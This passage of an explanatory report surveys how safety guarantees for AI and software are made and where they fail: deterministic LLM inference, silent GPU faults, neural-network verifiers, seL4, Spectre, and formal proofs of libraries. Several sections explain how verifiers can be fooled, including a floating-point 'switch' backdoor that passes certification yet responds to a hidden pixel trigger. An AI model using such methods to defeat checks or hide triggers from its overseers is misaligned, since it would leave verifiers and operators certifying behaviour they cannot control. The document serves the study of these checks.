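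The differences in a real model are usually tiny, but they can change which token is chosen when two have almost the same score. The model then continues from a different token, and the answers diverge. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found the problem especially pronounced in reasoning models, where a rounding difference in the early tokens can change the chain of reasoning and affect accuracy. *DiFR* (2025) adds that in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some parts of the network, the choice of parts can also depend on the other requests in the batch.

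The server as a whole may still be deterministic, since the same requests in the same batches would give the same outputs, but a customer controls only one of those requests.

### One prompt, 1,000 times

Thinking Machines sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, an open model from Alibaba, with the temperature at 0. It got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. The answers were all identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

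The engineers fixed this by making the model's calculations batch-invariant, so that a request gets the same result whatever else is in the batch. Let Fₙ be the calculation for a batch of n requests. If the same request is in position i of a batch X and position j of a batch X′, batch invariance requires

Fₙ(X)ᵢ = Fₘ(X′)ⱼ

for all batch sizes n and m and all positions i and j.

To give the same output every time, the software has to add numbers in the same order at every batch size. This is hardest in attention, the step in which the model relates each token to the earlier ones. Standard software might divide 1,000 earlier tokens into four groups of 250 to keep four processors occupied, but use a different number of groups when the server is busier. The batch-invariant version always uses groups of 256, so 1,000 tokens become three groups of 256 and one of 232. With the batch-invariant calculations,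 all 1,000 answers about Feynman were the same.

Deterministic execution is slower because the GPU can no longer use whichever arrangement is fastest for the current batch. Thinking Machines measured the slowdown on a smaller model, Qwen3-8B. Generating 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version, and 42 seconds after the engineers improved the attention step.

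### What serving software offers in 2026

Two widely used open-source programs for running language models, vLLM and SGLang, now have deterministic modes. Both are off by default, and vLLM's *Batch Invariance* still describes its version as a beta. According to SGLang's *Deterministic Inference*, users can keep random sampling, with a temperature above 0, and still get the same answer to the same prompt every time if they supply the same seed, a number that determines all the random choices.

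Estimates of how much deterministic output slows a model down vary a lot. Zhao and colleagues found that batch-invariant calculations reduced a server's token output by up to 74%. Their own method keeps most of the fast calculations and holds the batch size constant by filling empty places with dummy entries. It produced 15% to 324% more tokens than the batch-invariant approach. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that it uses batch-invariant calculations throughout training and deployment with minimal loss of performance. The slowdown seems to depend mostly on how much engineering work a company puts in.

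The deterministic modes don't always give identical results either, despite their name. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) varied the batch size, the way the server cut up long prompts and its reuse of earlier results, and compared the scores bit by bit. On Llama 3.1 8B, three of the four deterministic configurations matched every time. On Gemma 3 4B, all four had mismatches in every kind of test, and vLLM's two configurations failed all 90 comparisons in which the server cut up the prompt differently. These mismatches aren't necessarily bugs, as Qin and colleagues point out, and vLLM's list of tested models doesn't include Gemma 3.

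Qin and colleagues then built a server program and proved that it is deterministic. Their specification requires that two requests with the same prompt and the same starting state for random sampling get identical scores and tokens at every position both answers have reached. The main difficulty is the cache, where the server keeps intermediate results to avoid recomputing them. Like the insulin pump's proof, this one uses an invariant. Every cached value equals the value the server would get by starting from scratch, so reusing the cache can never change an answer.

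The program is about 14,000 lines long and its proof about 65,000. The proof assumes that the compiler and the GPU work correctly, and it covers only a single GPU with a fixed model and fixed settings. It also doesn't show that the answers are good. Qin and colleagues note that a program that always returned zeros would also meet their specification.

### What repeatability buys

If an AI agent running on a deterministic system deletes a customer's files, engineers can replay the recorded inputs to reproduce the deletion, then change one input at a time until they find the cause. On an ordinary server, the mistake might not recur, because it may have depended on a batch of requests that nobody can reconstruct.

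Audits also become simpler. To check that a company used the model it claims to use, an auditor can run that model once on the same prompt and check whether the outputs match exactly, as *DiFR* describes. However, the auditor needs a setup that matches the company's. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) lists GPU type and attention software among the relevant factors, and companies often run one model on several types of GPU.

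Determinism also lets developers compare versions of a model exactly. Zhao and colleagues cite hosted models whose scores on a task differed by up to 70% between the best and worst of several supposedly identical runs. With that much noise, a new version can look safer by chance. Each test is also more informative on a deterministic system, because one run shows how the system responds to that prompt. Without determinism, if a prompt gets a harmful answer in 8 of every 1,000 runs, a tester who tries it 100 times has a 45% chance of never seeing the harmful answer.

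Determinism helps with proofs mainly by making the model a fixed function f from prompts to answers, with the seed counted as part of the prompt. A safety theorem then has to hold only for every allowed prompt x. On an ordinary server the answer is f(x, b), where b is the rest of the batch, so the theorem also has to hold for every b, which is harder to prove. Determinism doesn't remove rounding errors, which can invalidate the results of verifiers that treat a neural network's arithmetic as exact.

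### What it does not buy

A deterministic model that gives one person instructions for making a nerve agent will give them to everyone who sends the same prompt to the same setup. This helps attackers, because a prompt that works once will keep working. The fix also uses one order of addition without regard to which answer is better, so the harmful answer that used to appear in 8 of 1,000 runs will now appear either always or never, depending on luck.

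Determinism also doesn't constrain how the answers to two different prompts are related. A user who adds a comma has sent a new prompt, and f can give it a completely different answer. In the Feynman experiment, rounding alone changed the text, and rewording a prompt generally changes the scores by much more than rounding does.

So testers would have to try every prompt separately, and there are far too many. With 100,000 possible tokens, the number of prompts that are exactly 1,000 tokens long is

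100,000¹⁰⁰⁰ = (10⁵)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 10⁵⁰⁰⁰.

There are 10¹⁰⁰ possible prompts of 20 tokens, which is about the length of a sentence. A computer that had tested a billion billion prompts every second since the Big Bang would have tested fewer than 10³⁶ of them.

Testers can take a random sample instead. If 10 million randomly chosen prompts all pass, testers can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 10 million prompts drawn the same way would fail. At that rate, a service that answers a billion prompts a day could still give up to 300 harmful answers daily. The estimate also doesn't apply to attackers, who don't choose their prompts at random.

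### Chips that silently get the answer wrong

Everything so far has assumed that the chip computes correctly. Sometimes a chip produces a wrong number without crashing or reporting an error. Engineers call this silent data corruption. Meta (2025) puts the rate in its data centres at about one fault per thousand devices. The traditional worry, random bit flips from causes such as cosmic rays, had fallen to about one per million.

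Google's figures are similar. Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues (2025), in *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing*, estimate that about 1,000 of every million chips in Google's data centres cause silent errors. The rate ranged from 318 to 1,857 per million across 11 types of machine, and newer generations were not much better. Among processors already known to be faulty, the median rate was 820,000 wrong outputs per billion hours of checking, or about one every 51 days, so a test lasting a few hours can easily miss the fault.

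Faulty chips also break determinism. Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, studied 35 million GPU-hours of training at ByteDance and found 18 incidents of silent corruption, only three of which caused a visible failure. They ran the same small training program 50 times with identical settings on one faulty GPU, and one run went wrong. They traced the error to a matrix multiplication in which one result should have been −8.58 × 10²⁰, but the GPU occasionally returned a number near zero, a large number with the wrong sign, or infinity.

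Testing the chips before use doesn't solve this. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a separate study of 23 defective GPUs at ByteDance, found that standard stress tests missed more than 60% of them. Some of the 23 failed every time they repeated the calculation that had exposed the fault, while others failed as rarely as once in 100 million attempts. About 40% of the faults first appeared around a year after the company put the GPU into service. A server that was deterministic when an auditor inspected it may therefore no longer be deterministic a year later.

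Deterministic software does make these faults easier to find. Two healthy GPUs running the same deterministic calculation must agree on every bit, so a mismatch means something is broken. ByteDance's engineers replay suspicious training steps on separate groups of GPUs and compare the results. Zheng and colleagues report that this cut debugging time by 70%, while making the training deterministic slowed it by less than 0.01%.

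Safety-critical systems often go further and run every calculation on two or three chips at once. Mitra and colleagues consider this too demanding for ordinary data-centre chips because it multiplies the computing and energy required. An operator could instead run the model on unduplicated hardware and use three chips only for a small deterministic check outside the model, which would require much less extra computing and energy.

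## Neural networks for aircraft collision avoidance

A language model accepts too many prompts for anyone to test them all. A proof could cover every prompt, and researchers have found proofs of this kind for much smaller neural networks. Their standard example is ACAS Xu, an experimental system that advises a drone which way to turn when another aircraft comes near.

ACAS Xu is related to TCAS, the collision-avoidance equipment that every large airliner must carry. Its designers worked out the best advice for each situation in advance and stored it in a table of more than 2 gigabytes. Certified aircraft computers might not have room for that, so engineers trained 45 small neural networks, which together need less than 3 megabytes, to imitate the table. Engineers had checked earlier versions of such systems in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but a network's inputs vary continuously, so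 bad advice could lie between any two tested points. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) introduced a way to rule out such errors.

### Seven inputs and five kinds of advice

The system receives the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), its direction, its heading relative to the drone's, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advice. The last two inputs select one of 45 networks, one for each combination of nine values for the time and five for the previous advice. The selected network takes the other five inputs.

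Each network has 300 units in six layers and about 13,000 parameters. It produces five scores, one for each possible piece of advice: "clear of conflict" (no turn needed), a weak left or right turn at 1.5 degrees per second, or a strong left or right turn at 3 degrees per second. The system gives the advice with the lowest score.

### How Reluplex proves a property

Every unit computes a weighted sum z of the previous layer's outputs and then applies the function

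ReLU(z) = max(0, z).

If z is negative, the unit is off and outputs 0. Otherwise it is on and passes z through unchanged. With a fixed set of units on, the whole network is a linear formula. A standard algorithm called simplex can then determine whether any input meets a list of linear conditions. To prove a property, Reluplex searches for an input that violates it. If no combination of on and off units allows a violation, the property holds.

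With 300 units there are 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Katz and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast on every network. But many of the combinations are impossible, as a network with two units shows. Let x be the input and y the output, with

a = max(0, x), b = max(0, −x), y = a + b.

The property to prove is that y is at most 1 whenever x lies between −1 and 1. Simple bounds aren't enough, because a and b can each be as large as 1, which only shows that y is at most 2. So the solver splits on the first unit:

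- If the first unit is on, x is at least 0. Then −x is at most 0, so the second unit outputs 0 and y = x, which is at most 1.
- If the first unit is off, x is at most 0. Then a = 0 and y = −x, which is also at most 1.

Neither case allows a violation, so the property holds. Two units have four combinations, but only two cases needed checking because settling the first unit also settled the second. On the ACAS Xu networks, splitting on about 10% of the units often settled all the others.

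Reluplex also delays splitting on a unit until it has repaired that unit five times. Suppose the question is whether y can reach 0.5 when x lies between 0 and 1. The solver starts with every value at 0, sets y to 0.5, and sets a to 0.5 to match. Now a no longer equals max(0, x), so the solver repairs the unit by raising x to 0.5. The second unit's input becomes −0.5 and its output of 0 is correct, so the solver has found that y can reach 0.5 without splitting.

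### Ten properties and their results

Katz and colleagues tested ten properties, which took about ten days of computing in total, not counting the attempts that ran out of time.

| | Property | Networks tested | Result | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intruder distant and much slower: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit | 45 | Proved for 41, timed out for 4 | 110 |
| 2 | Same situation: "clear of conflict" never gets the worst score | 36 | Proved for 1, false for 35 | 23 |
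| 3 | Intruder straight ahead and approaching: the network advises a turn | 42 | Proved | 7.8 |
| 4 | Intruder straight ahead, flying away more slowly than the drone: the network advises a turn | 42 | Proved | 3.5 |
| 5 | Intruder near and approaching from the left: strong right | 1 | Proved | 5.4 |
| 6 | Intruder far enough away: clear of conflict | 1 | Proved | 50 |
| 7 | Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | Timed out | – |
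| 8 | Large vertical separation after "weak left": clear of conflict or weak left | 1 | False | 11 |
| 9 | Intruder nearby after "weak right": strong left | 1 | Proved | 28 |
| 10 | Intruder far away: clear of conflict | 1 | Proved | 5.5 |

Property 2 failed because it was too strict. The networks tend to repeat their previous advice, which the researchers considered acceptable. Property 8 failed because Reluplex found an input on which the network disagreed with the original table, and the researchers planned to retrain the network.

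Property 3 applies when all of these conditions hold:

- the intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away
- its direction is within 0.06 radians (about 3.4 degrees) of straight ahead
- its relative heading is at least 3.10 radians, where 3.14 would be exactly head-on
- the drone flies at 980 feet per second or more, and the intruder at 960 or more.

For all of the infinitely many inputs in this region, the network never gives "clear of conflict" the lowest score, so it advises a turn. But the aircraft are approaching each other at 1,940 feet per second or more, which leaves them less than a second. In that time, even a strong turn moves the drone only about 20 feet sideways. If both aircraft are at the same altitude, the advice guaranteed by the proof comes too late to help.

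### Certificates that rounding can break

The simplex method is exact in theory, but Reluplex ran it in floating point because exact arithmetic is usually at least ten times slower. Katz and colleagues monitored the accumulated rounding error and rebuilt the equations when the error grew too large, but acknowledged that this did not guarantee soundness. The networks themselves also run in floating point, where the order of additions can change the result.

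*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) uses rounding errors to attack MIPVerify, a verifier that certifies that no small change to an image's pixels will change the label an image classifier gives it. Jia and Rinard darkened an image until MIPVerify could only just certify it. They then took the altered version that came closest to getting a different label, and changed its pixels at random by about two parts in ten million until rounding errors made the real network misclassify it. MIPVerify had certified that no such image existed.

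The false premise was that the network computes with exact real numbers. Jia and Rinard recommend including the actual software's rounding errors in the proof, or using quantized networks, which avoid floating point. Their images all lie extremely close to the boundary between two labels, so a proof that required a margin larger than the worst possible rounding error would have excluded them.

A small fixed margin does not help if the attacker designs the network. Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, built a network with a unit that computes

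ω − ω + 1,

where ω is larger than 2⁵³, or about nine million billion. The real network subtracts first and gets 1. The verifier's solver may add the 1 first, lose it to rounding, and get 0. The unit works as a switch that the attacker can turn on in the real network, while the verifier calculates that it is always off. The researchers tried 8,500 settings with three different solvers, and MIPVerify wrongly certified the network every time.

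Such a large weight is easy to spot, so they also spread it over 20 layers, where weights of around 6.5 give the same product. The attack still nearly always worked. They then showed how to attach the switch to a network that reads handwritten digits. The extended network passes verification just as the original does, but an attacker can trigger any behaviour by brightening the top left pixel, which is black in every image of the standard dataset.

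The false premise here was that the verifier and the network do the same arithmetic. Adding tiny random changes to the weights defeats this attack, but Zombori and colleagues expect other attacks to work. They also suspect that deterministic execution would not be enough, because an attacker could exploit any fixed order of addition. The verifier would have to model that order exactly. A regulator that certifies other people's networks has reason to fear such an attack, though an aircraft maker that trains its own has little.

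### Good advice that ends in a collision

Even with perfect arithmetic, each of the ten properties covers only a single piece of advice. ACAS Xu gives new advice every second, and following it changes the situation for the next second. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, tried to prove that the networks prevent collisions over an entire encounter. They assumed favorable conditions, in which the intruder flies straight at a constant speed, the sensors are perfect, and the drone follows all advice instantly and exactly. They defined a collision as the aircraft coming within 500 feet of each other at the same altitude.

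Bak and Tran worked backwards from every possible collision. They divided the collisions into 1,267,200 groups and calculated where the aircraft must have been a second earlier. They kept only the positions from which the networks' advice would have led to the collision, and repeated this second by second. If they eventually had no positions left, the system was safe. If they reached a position where the aircraft were more than 60,760 feet (ten nautical miles) apart, the system had failed from the start of an encounter. To keep the number of cases finite, they rounded positions, speeds and headings to a grid. They then replayed each collision without the rounding to check that it was real.

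Real collisions turned up within a minute. In one, the drone is already moving away from the intruder's path when the system turns it back into danger. In another, the advice switches from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the collision, just as the intruder's direction passes from −180 to 180 degrees. These are the same direction, but the network receives them as very different numbers.

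Random simulation would probably have missed the worst cases. Bak and Tran simulated flights in batches of 1.5 million, and averaged about 17 collisions per batch when both aircraft were at the same altitude. When the aircraft started at different altitudes, only about one flight in 20 million ended in a collision.

None of this contradicts the Reluplex proofs. Nobody had proved that good advice at each moment makes the whole flight safe, though Katz and colleagues had suggested checking this.

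The proposed repair is to have the product itself round its inputs to a grid before running the network. The system then behaves like a large table, and a computer can check every entry that matters. Bak and Tran proved this version safe in 32 minutes, but only for drones flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. That is 680 to 820 miles per hour, around the speed of sound, and most drones fly slower, so the guarantee doesn't cover them. Bak and Tran had already found a collision in the original system at 964 feet per second. The proof also checks for collisions only once a second, and two aircraft flying head-on at these speeds can move more than 2,000 feet closer together between checks. Bak and Tran say that known methods could extend the proof to cover the time between checks.

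### When the inputs are false

All these proofs assume that the network receives correct positions and speeds. Under property 5, the network advises a strong right turn when an intruder is near and approaching from the left. If a faulty sensor reports an intruder on the right as being on the left, the proof guarantees that the network will advise the drone to turn towards it. Bad measurements have caused aircraft accidents.

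The solution is to set a bound on sensor error, as with the insulin pump. Reluplex can prove that a network's advice stays the same if every input shifts by up to some amount δ. Katz and colleagues tested this at five input points in one network. At three of them, the advice held for δ = 0.1, the largest shift they tried. At the other two, it held for δ = 0.025 but could change at δ = 0.05. An earlier study of a simpler system related to ACAS Xu allowed for sensor errors and pilot delay throughout an encounter. According to Bak and Tran, that analysis took 227 processor-hours even though it considered only one speed for each aircraft.

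### The verification competitions

Verifiers have improved a lot since Reluplex. The best ones now use graphics chips to calculate upper and lower limits on what each layer can output, and split into cases only where the limits are too loose. Researchers have compared verifiers in a yearly competition, VNN-COMP, since 2020. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that eight teams took part in 2025. The 2026 edition had 13 tools and 3,618 problems, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026). The problems still include the ACAS Xu properties, but each tool now gets 116 seconds per problem, whereas the original runs took up to several days.

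The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, either by proving the property or by finding a counterexample. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Bak and a colleague had built it in two months by having Anthropic's Claude write the code.

The networks ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million. The largest is an image classifier, and some of its verification problems allow only one pixel to change. Transformers, the type of network behind language models, are much harder to verify. The transformer benchmark uses two image classifiers with 68,000 to 76,000 parameters, which its designers deliberately kept small. The property to be verified is that the label stays the same if no pixel's brightness changes by more than 1/255 of the full range.

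Other problems concern the stability of a drone's controller or the limits of a power grid. One set involves chatbots, including medical ones. A language model turns sentences into lists of 30 numbers, and a network with about 4,000 parameters sorts the lists into two classes. The tools have to prove that every list in a box around the lists for a sentence and its generated paraphrases gets the same label. The proof does not cover the language model, and a paraphrase that nobody generated may fall outside the box.

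Verifiers also make mistakes. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong verdict or claimed a violation without a valid counterexample. Agate had 955 such results, NeuralSAT 94, nnenum 58 and the winner one. Agate's total was partly due to a last-minute bug in how it wrote out counterexamples. These counts are probably too low, because the organisers don't know the right answer to most problems, and for those they can detect a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require tools to output proofs that a separate program can check.

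Rounding also caused problems here. Under the old rules, counterexamples could violate the stated limits by up to a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both could count as correct. In 2026 the organisers ran every counterexample on one fixed software setup. A counterexample that narrowly violated the limits could still earn points, but it no longer overturned another tool's proof.

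### Bounds on what a language model will say

These verifiers check whether a network's output is right or wrong, but a language model with random sampling gives each possible reply a probability. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that takes one prompt and calculates limits on the probability that the reply passes a fixed test, such as a program that checks for toxic language.

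BEAVER builds a tree of possible replies. Each run of the model gives the probability of every possible next token, and BEAVER always extends the most probable unfinished reply. Suppose finished replies with a total probability of 0.55 have passed the test, others with a total of 0.15 have failed, and the remaining 0.30 is unresolved. The probability of a passing reply is then between 0.55 and 0.85. These limits are valid whenever the search stops, and more computing can only tighten them.

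Wadhwa and colleagues applied BEAVER to five open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. They called a prompt safe if the reply had at least a 90% chance of passing, and risky otherwise. Most prompts included instructions designed to provoke bad behaviour. For Llama-3.3-70B, the largest model, BEAVER certified 279 of 300 toxicity prompts as risky and one as safe, and left 20 undecided. With the same amount of computation, random sampling certified only 34 as risky. On a test for insecure code, BEAVER certified 155 prompts as risky and 25 as safe, and left 120 undecided.

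The method is better at showing that a prompt is risky than at showing that it is safe. A prompt certified as safe may still produce a toxic reply one time in ten, and a reply counts as toxic only if the testing program flags it. The replies were at most 32 tokens long, and the tree grows rapidly as replies get longer. For models that reason before answering, BEAVER covered only the answer that follows a given chain of reasoning. It still found that in two such models, 22% and 49% of the chains that drafted secure code led to an answer it certified as risky.

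These results are very far from a proof about a frontier model's behaviour. A proof that such a model never helps anyone make a nerve agent would have to cover every prompt, as well as replies and actions that run to many thousands of tokens. It would also need a precise definition of "help". The competition's verifiers can cover infinitely many inputs at once, but only for far smaller networks and usually for slight variations on one input. BEAVER works on models with billions of parameters, but it checks one prompt at a time and takes about two minutes for each.

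## Verified software under attack

Ordinary software consists of explicit instructions, which makes it much easier to verify than a neural network. Some verified programs have been in use for years, and attackers and testers have tried hard to break them. The best known is seL4, an operating-system kernel that the Australian research centre NICTA finished verifying in 2009.

A kernel controls a computer's hardware and decides which program may use which part of memory. Suppose an operator runs an AI on the same computer as a gate, a separate program that allows or blocks each of the AI's actions. The gate depends on the kernel, because anyone who takes over the kernel can rewrite the gate.

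### What the seL4 team proved

seL4's specification describes in mathematical logic what each kernel operation should do. If B(code) is the set of all behaviours the C code can produce, and B(spec) is the set the specification allows, the 2009 theorem is

B(code) ⊆ B(spec).

Any property that holds for every behaviour in the specification therefore also holds for the code. For example, the specification allows no crashes, so the code can't crash if the assumptions are true. In 2011 the team used the same link to prove integrity, which means a program can't change data without permission.

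The team's 2013 proof of confidentiality was harder because it had to compare two runs. If the runs differ only in a secret, a program without permission to read that secret must observe the same things in both. The 2009 theorem doesn't guarantee this, because a specification can leave choices open, such as which of two waiting programs to run next. Code that ran one program when a secret bit was 0 and the other when it was 1 would match the specification and still reveal the bit. The team had to remove such choices from the specification, so this security proof depends on a kind of determinism.

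The kernel has about 8,700 lines of C. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), the original proof ran to 200,000 lines and took 20 person-years. People using the kernel had found 16 defects before verification was fully under way, and verification found another 144.

The team published a list of what the proof assumes. The hardware must behave as the model describes, and the boot code, hand-written assembly code and cache-management code must be correct. Direct memory access (DMA) lets a device such as a network card copy data into memory without going through the processor, so an attacker who controls the device could overwrite the kernel. Operators therefore have to switch DMA off, trust the software that controls it, or add hardware that restricts it. The confidentiality proof also does not cover what a program can learn by measuring time.

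The 2009 proof also assumed a correct C compiler. The team later removed that assumption for some processors by proving that the compiled machine code matches the C code. *seL4 on RISC-V verified to binary code* (microkerneldude, 2021) reports this result for RISC-V, an openly published processor design. The proof rules out sabotage like Thompson's compiler back door, and the more ordinary risk that the compiler's developers and the kernel's developers interpret the rules of C differently.

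### The DARPA helicopter exercise

DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested seL4 on Boeing's Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly without a pilot. Engineers rebuilt its mission computer's software so that seL4 kept the parts separate. In 2015, DARPA gave a team of professional attackers full control of one part, an ordinary Linux system that handled the camera, and six weeks to attack the rest. They couldn't break out of the Linux system or reach the flight controls.

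Most of the helicopter's software was unverified, including Linux, which the engineers never tried to verify and within which the attackers could do whatever they liked. The engineers needed only the verified kernel's guarantee that the Linux part couldn't access the other parts' memory. This is probably the best practical argument for putting a small amount of verified code around a large amount of untrusted code.

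Six weeks of failed attacks do not prove that the system was secure, since another team might have found a vulnerability. But the exercise did test assumptions behind the proof, such as how the real chip behaved and how engineers had configured the system. It would not have revealed harm through a permitted channel. For example, if the flight software had steered by the camera's pictures, the attackers could have sent it false ones without breaking the kernel's rules.

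### Why Spectre lay outside the proof

In January 2018, researchers published Spectre, a family of flaws in most modern processors. To save time, a processor guesses which instructions will come next and runs them early. If the guess is wrong, it discards the results, but any data it fetched stays in the cache, a small, fast memory.

Suppose an attacker gets the processor to guess wrongly and run two instructions early. One reads a secret number between 0 and 255, and the other fetches the entry at that position in a table. The processor discards both results. The attacker then reads all 256 entries and times each read. If entry 83 arrives much faster than the others, the secret is 83.

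The processor model in seL4's proof leaves out speculative execution and timing. In the model, two runs that differ only in the secret look the same to an attacker, but on a real chip the attacker can tell them apart because one read is faster. The theorem is still true of the model. The seL4 team had listed timing as an exclusion, so a careful customer could have known before 2018 that the proof gave no protection against attacks of this kind. Spectre lets attackers read data but not change it, so the integrity proof was unaffected.

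### 105.8 million attempts to crash lean-zip

In 2026, ten AI agents wrote and verified lean-zip, a version of the widely used compression software zlib, in the proof language Lean. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break it in April 2026. One of lean-zip's main theorems is that

decompress(compress(data, level)) = data

for every compression level and all data smaller than one gigabyte. Users of compression software want exactly this, because it means they get their files back.

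The theorem has limits even if the trusted base is correct. A program that copied its input unchanged in both directions would satisfy it, though lean-zip also has proofs about the compression method itself. The theorem also covers only files that lean-zip's own compressor produced, and an attacker would send a file that no compressor had produced.

The blog's author removed the theorems and documentation from Claude's copy of the code, because Claude might give up early if it knew the code was verified, and also removed an optional link to the ordinary C version of zlib. Claude used fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of partly random inputs and watching for crashes. It ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, covering compression and five ways of reading compressed files or archives. It also wrote 48 files by hand, modelled on known attacks against zlib.

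The fuzzers ran the program 105,823,818 times and found four inputs that crashed it. None of the crashes came from a memory error in lean-zip's own code. Claude, which hadn't been told about the proofs, called it "one of the most memory-safe codebases I've analyzed".

One fault was a buffer overflow, in which a program writes more data into an area of memory than the area can hold. It was in Lean's runtime, the software that every Lean program needs to run. When a program requests memory, the runtime adds 24 bytes for its own records. Computers store these numbers with a fixed number of digits, so a very large request makes the sum wrap around to a small one, just as 24 + 99 gives 23 on a two-digit odometer. The runtime would then set aside about 23 bytes for an enormous amount of data. The fault affected every version of Lean 4 until then, and therefore many programs besides lean-zip.

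The other fault was in the part of lean-zip that reads archive headers. When a header gave an absurdly large file size, this parser accepted it without checking, requested more memory than the computer had, and crashed. No theorems had been proved about the parser. Trying to prove that it never requests more memory than the file's real size could justify would have exposed the fault, but nobody had written that specification.

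The runtime fault is harder to deal with, because every proof about a Lean program assumes that the runtime works. Proving more theorems about lean-zip would not have exposed it. Fuzzing could find it because it ran the actual program, including the runtime. Similarly, in 2011, testers using randomly generated programs found bugs in the unverified front end of CompCert, a C compiler, but none in its verified optimisation steps.

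### The dispute over libcrux

Bugs outside the verified part of a program need not reflect badly on the people who verified it, provided that everyone knows where the verified part ends. In February 2026, two companies publicly disagreed about where that was. Cryspen develops libcrux, a partly verified cryptographic library. On 5 February, Symbolic Software, a security consultancy, published five new vulnerabilities in libcrux and related Cryspen libraries.

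Cryspen replied a week later. In *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, Bhargavan (2026) explained that the proofs cover only certain modules, and that users must also trust the compiler, system libraries and verification tools. Two recent bugs were in unverified code, one in a fallback for a missing processor feature and the other in a wrapper around an older library, HACL\*. Bhargavan wrote that nobody had yet found a bug in libcrux's verified code, and that he would be very interested to hear of one that verification should have caught.

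HACL\*, which supplies code to Firefox and Linux, supports his general point. Its developers generated 135,000 lines of code from 245,000 lines of verified source and added 1,800 lines of unverified C. In nine years, most of the bugs that users found were in those 1,800 lines. Bhargavan also acknowledged that the developers had twice found errors in the specifications.

Symbolic Software replied the same day with *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (2026), in which it complained that Bhargavan had mentioned only two of six known vulnerabilities. One of the other four was in another Cryspen library, where a message counter could wrap around to zero, like the number in Lean's runtime. The library would then encrypt two messages with the same supposedly unique number, which can let an attacker read or forge messages. Symbolic Software also accused Cryspen of blocking its account and closing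 its proposed fixes, then adopting them. Bhargavan had asked reviewers in the post to be patient and work constructively with Cryspen.

The reply then described three errors in the verification of ML-KEM, a method for agreeing on secret keys that should resist quantum computers. ML-KEM shrinks numbers between 0 and 3,328 to d bits and later expands them again. To expand a stored value y, the official standard multiplies it by 3,329/2ᵈ and rounds to the nearest whole number. In whole-number arithmetic, this is

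⌊(3329y + 2ᵈ⁻¹) / 2ᵈ⌋,

where the brackets mean rounding down. Cryspen's specification had 1,664 in place of 2ᵈ⁻¹. With d = 4, the value 0 should expand to 0, but the specification gives ⌊1664/16⌋ = 104.

The specification is wrong, though Symbolic Software slightly overstates the error. It lists d = 11 among the settings where the two formulas disagree on every input, but at that setting they agree on 1,408 of the 2,048 possible values, including 0.

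Another error was in the specification of encryption, which added two polynomials in different forms without first converting one, like adding a length in feet to a length in metres. The remaining error was in a lemma, an intermediate step in a proof, which treated certain 12-bit numbers as always 0 or 1, though they can be as large as 4,095.

In both specification errors, the program behaved correctly, so an attempt to prove that it matched the specification would have failed and exposed the mistake. According to Symbolic Software, no such attempt was made, because the build settings made the proof tool accept the relevant modules without checking them. The module with the false lemma was on a list of slow modules that the tool skipped by default, and Symbolic Software found no automated process that turned on the full check. Cryspen's status table still listed that module as verified for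 correctness. But Bhargavan says in his post that every change must pass verification again before Cryspen accepts it. Both accounts could be true if the repeated verification also skipped the slow modules.

Bhargavan's claim about the verified code is true in a narrow sense, since none of the three errors makes libcrux compute a wrong answer. But Symbolic Software's criticism of the documentation is more important, because a customer who relied on the status table would have believed that a computer had checked proofs it had skipped. This problem is also much easier to fix than a flaw like Spectre, since it only takes running the checker on every module before publishing the table.

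### Proofs about 123 existing libraries

Until recently, most verified software was written specifically to be verified. On 22 October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* described work with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 existing open-source libraries. All of the libraries belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that continually fuzzes important open-source software.

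Anthropic and Theorem based their theorems on existing fuzz tests, each of which feeds data to a library function and checks for failures. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports their proof that, for any input under 64 megabytes, the compiled program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so no amount of fuzzing could have established this.

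The proofs concern the compiled RISC-V instructions, so they don't depend on the compiler. Claude wrote them in the proof language Rocq, and Rocq checked every step. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports a total of about 180 million lines of proof, with around 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 instructions. The project took a few weeks.

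Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that years of fuzzing had missed, according to OpenNET, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files. Failed proof attempts help find bugs because they often lead to the input that triggers the error. Where Claude had to change the code, the theorem covers the repaired version, and users with older copies still have the bug. Anthropic also published specifications for some programs that Claude couldn't prove safe.

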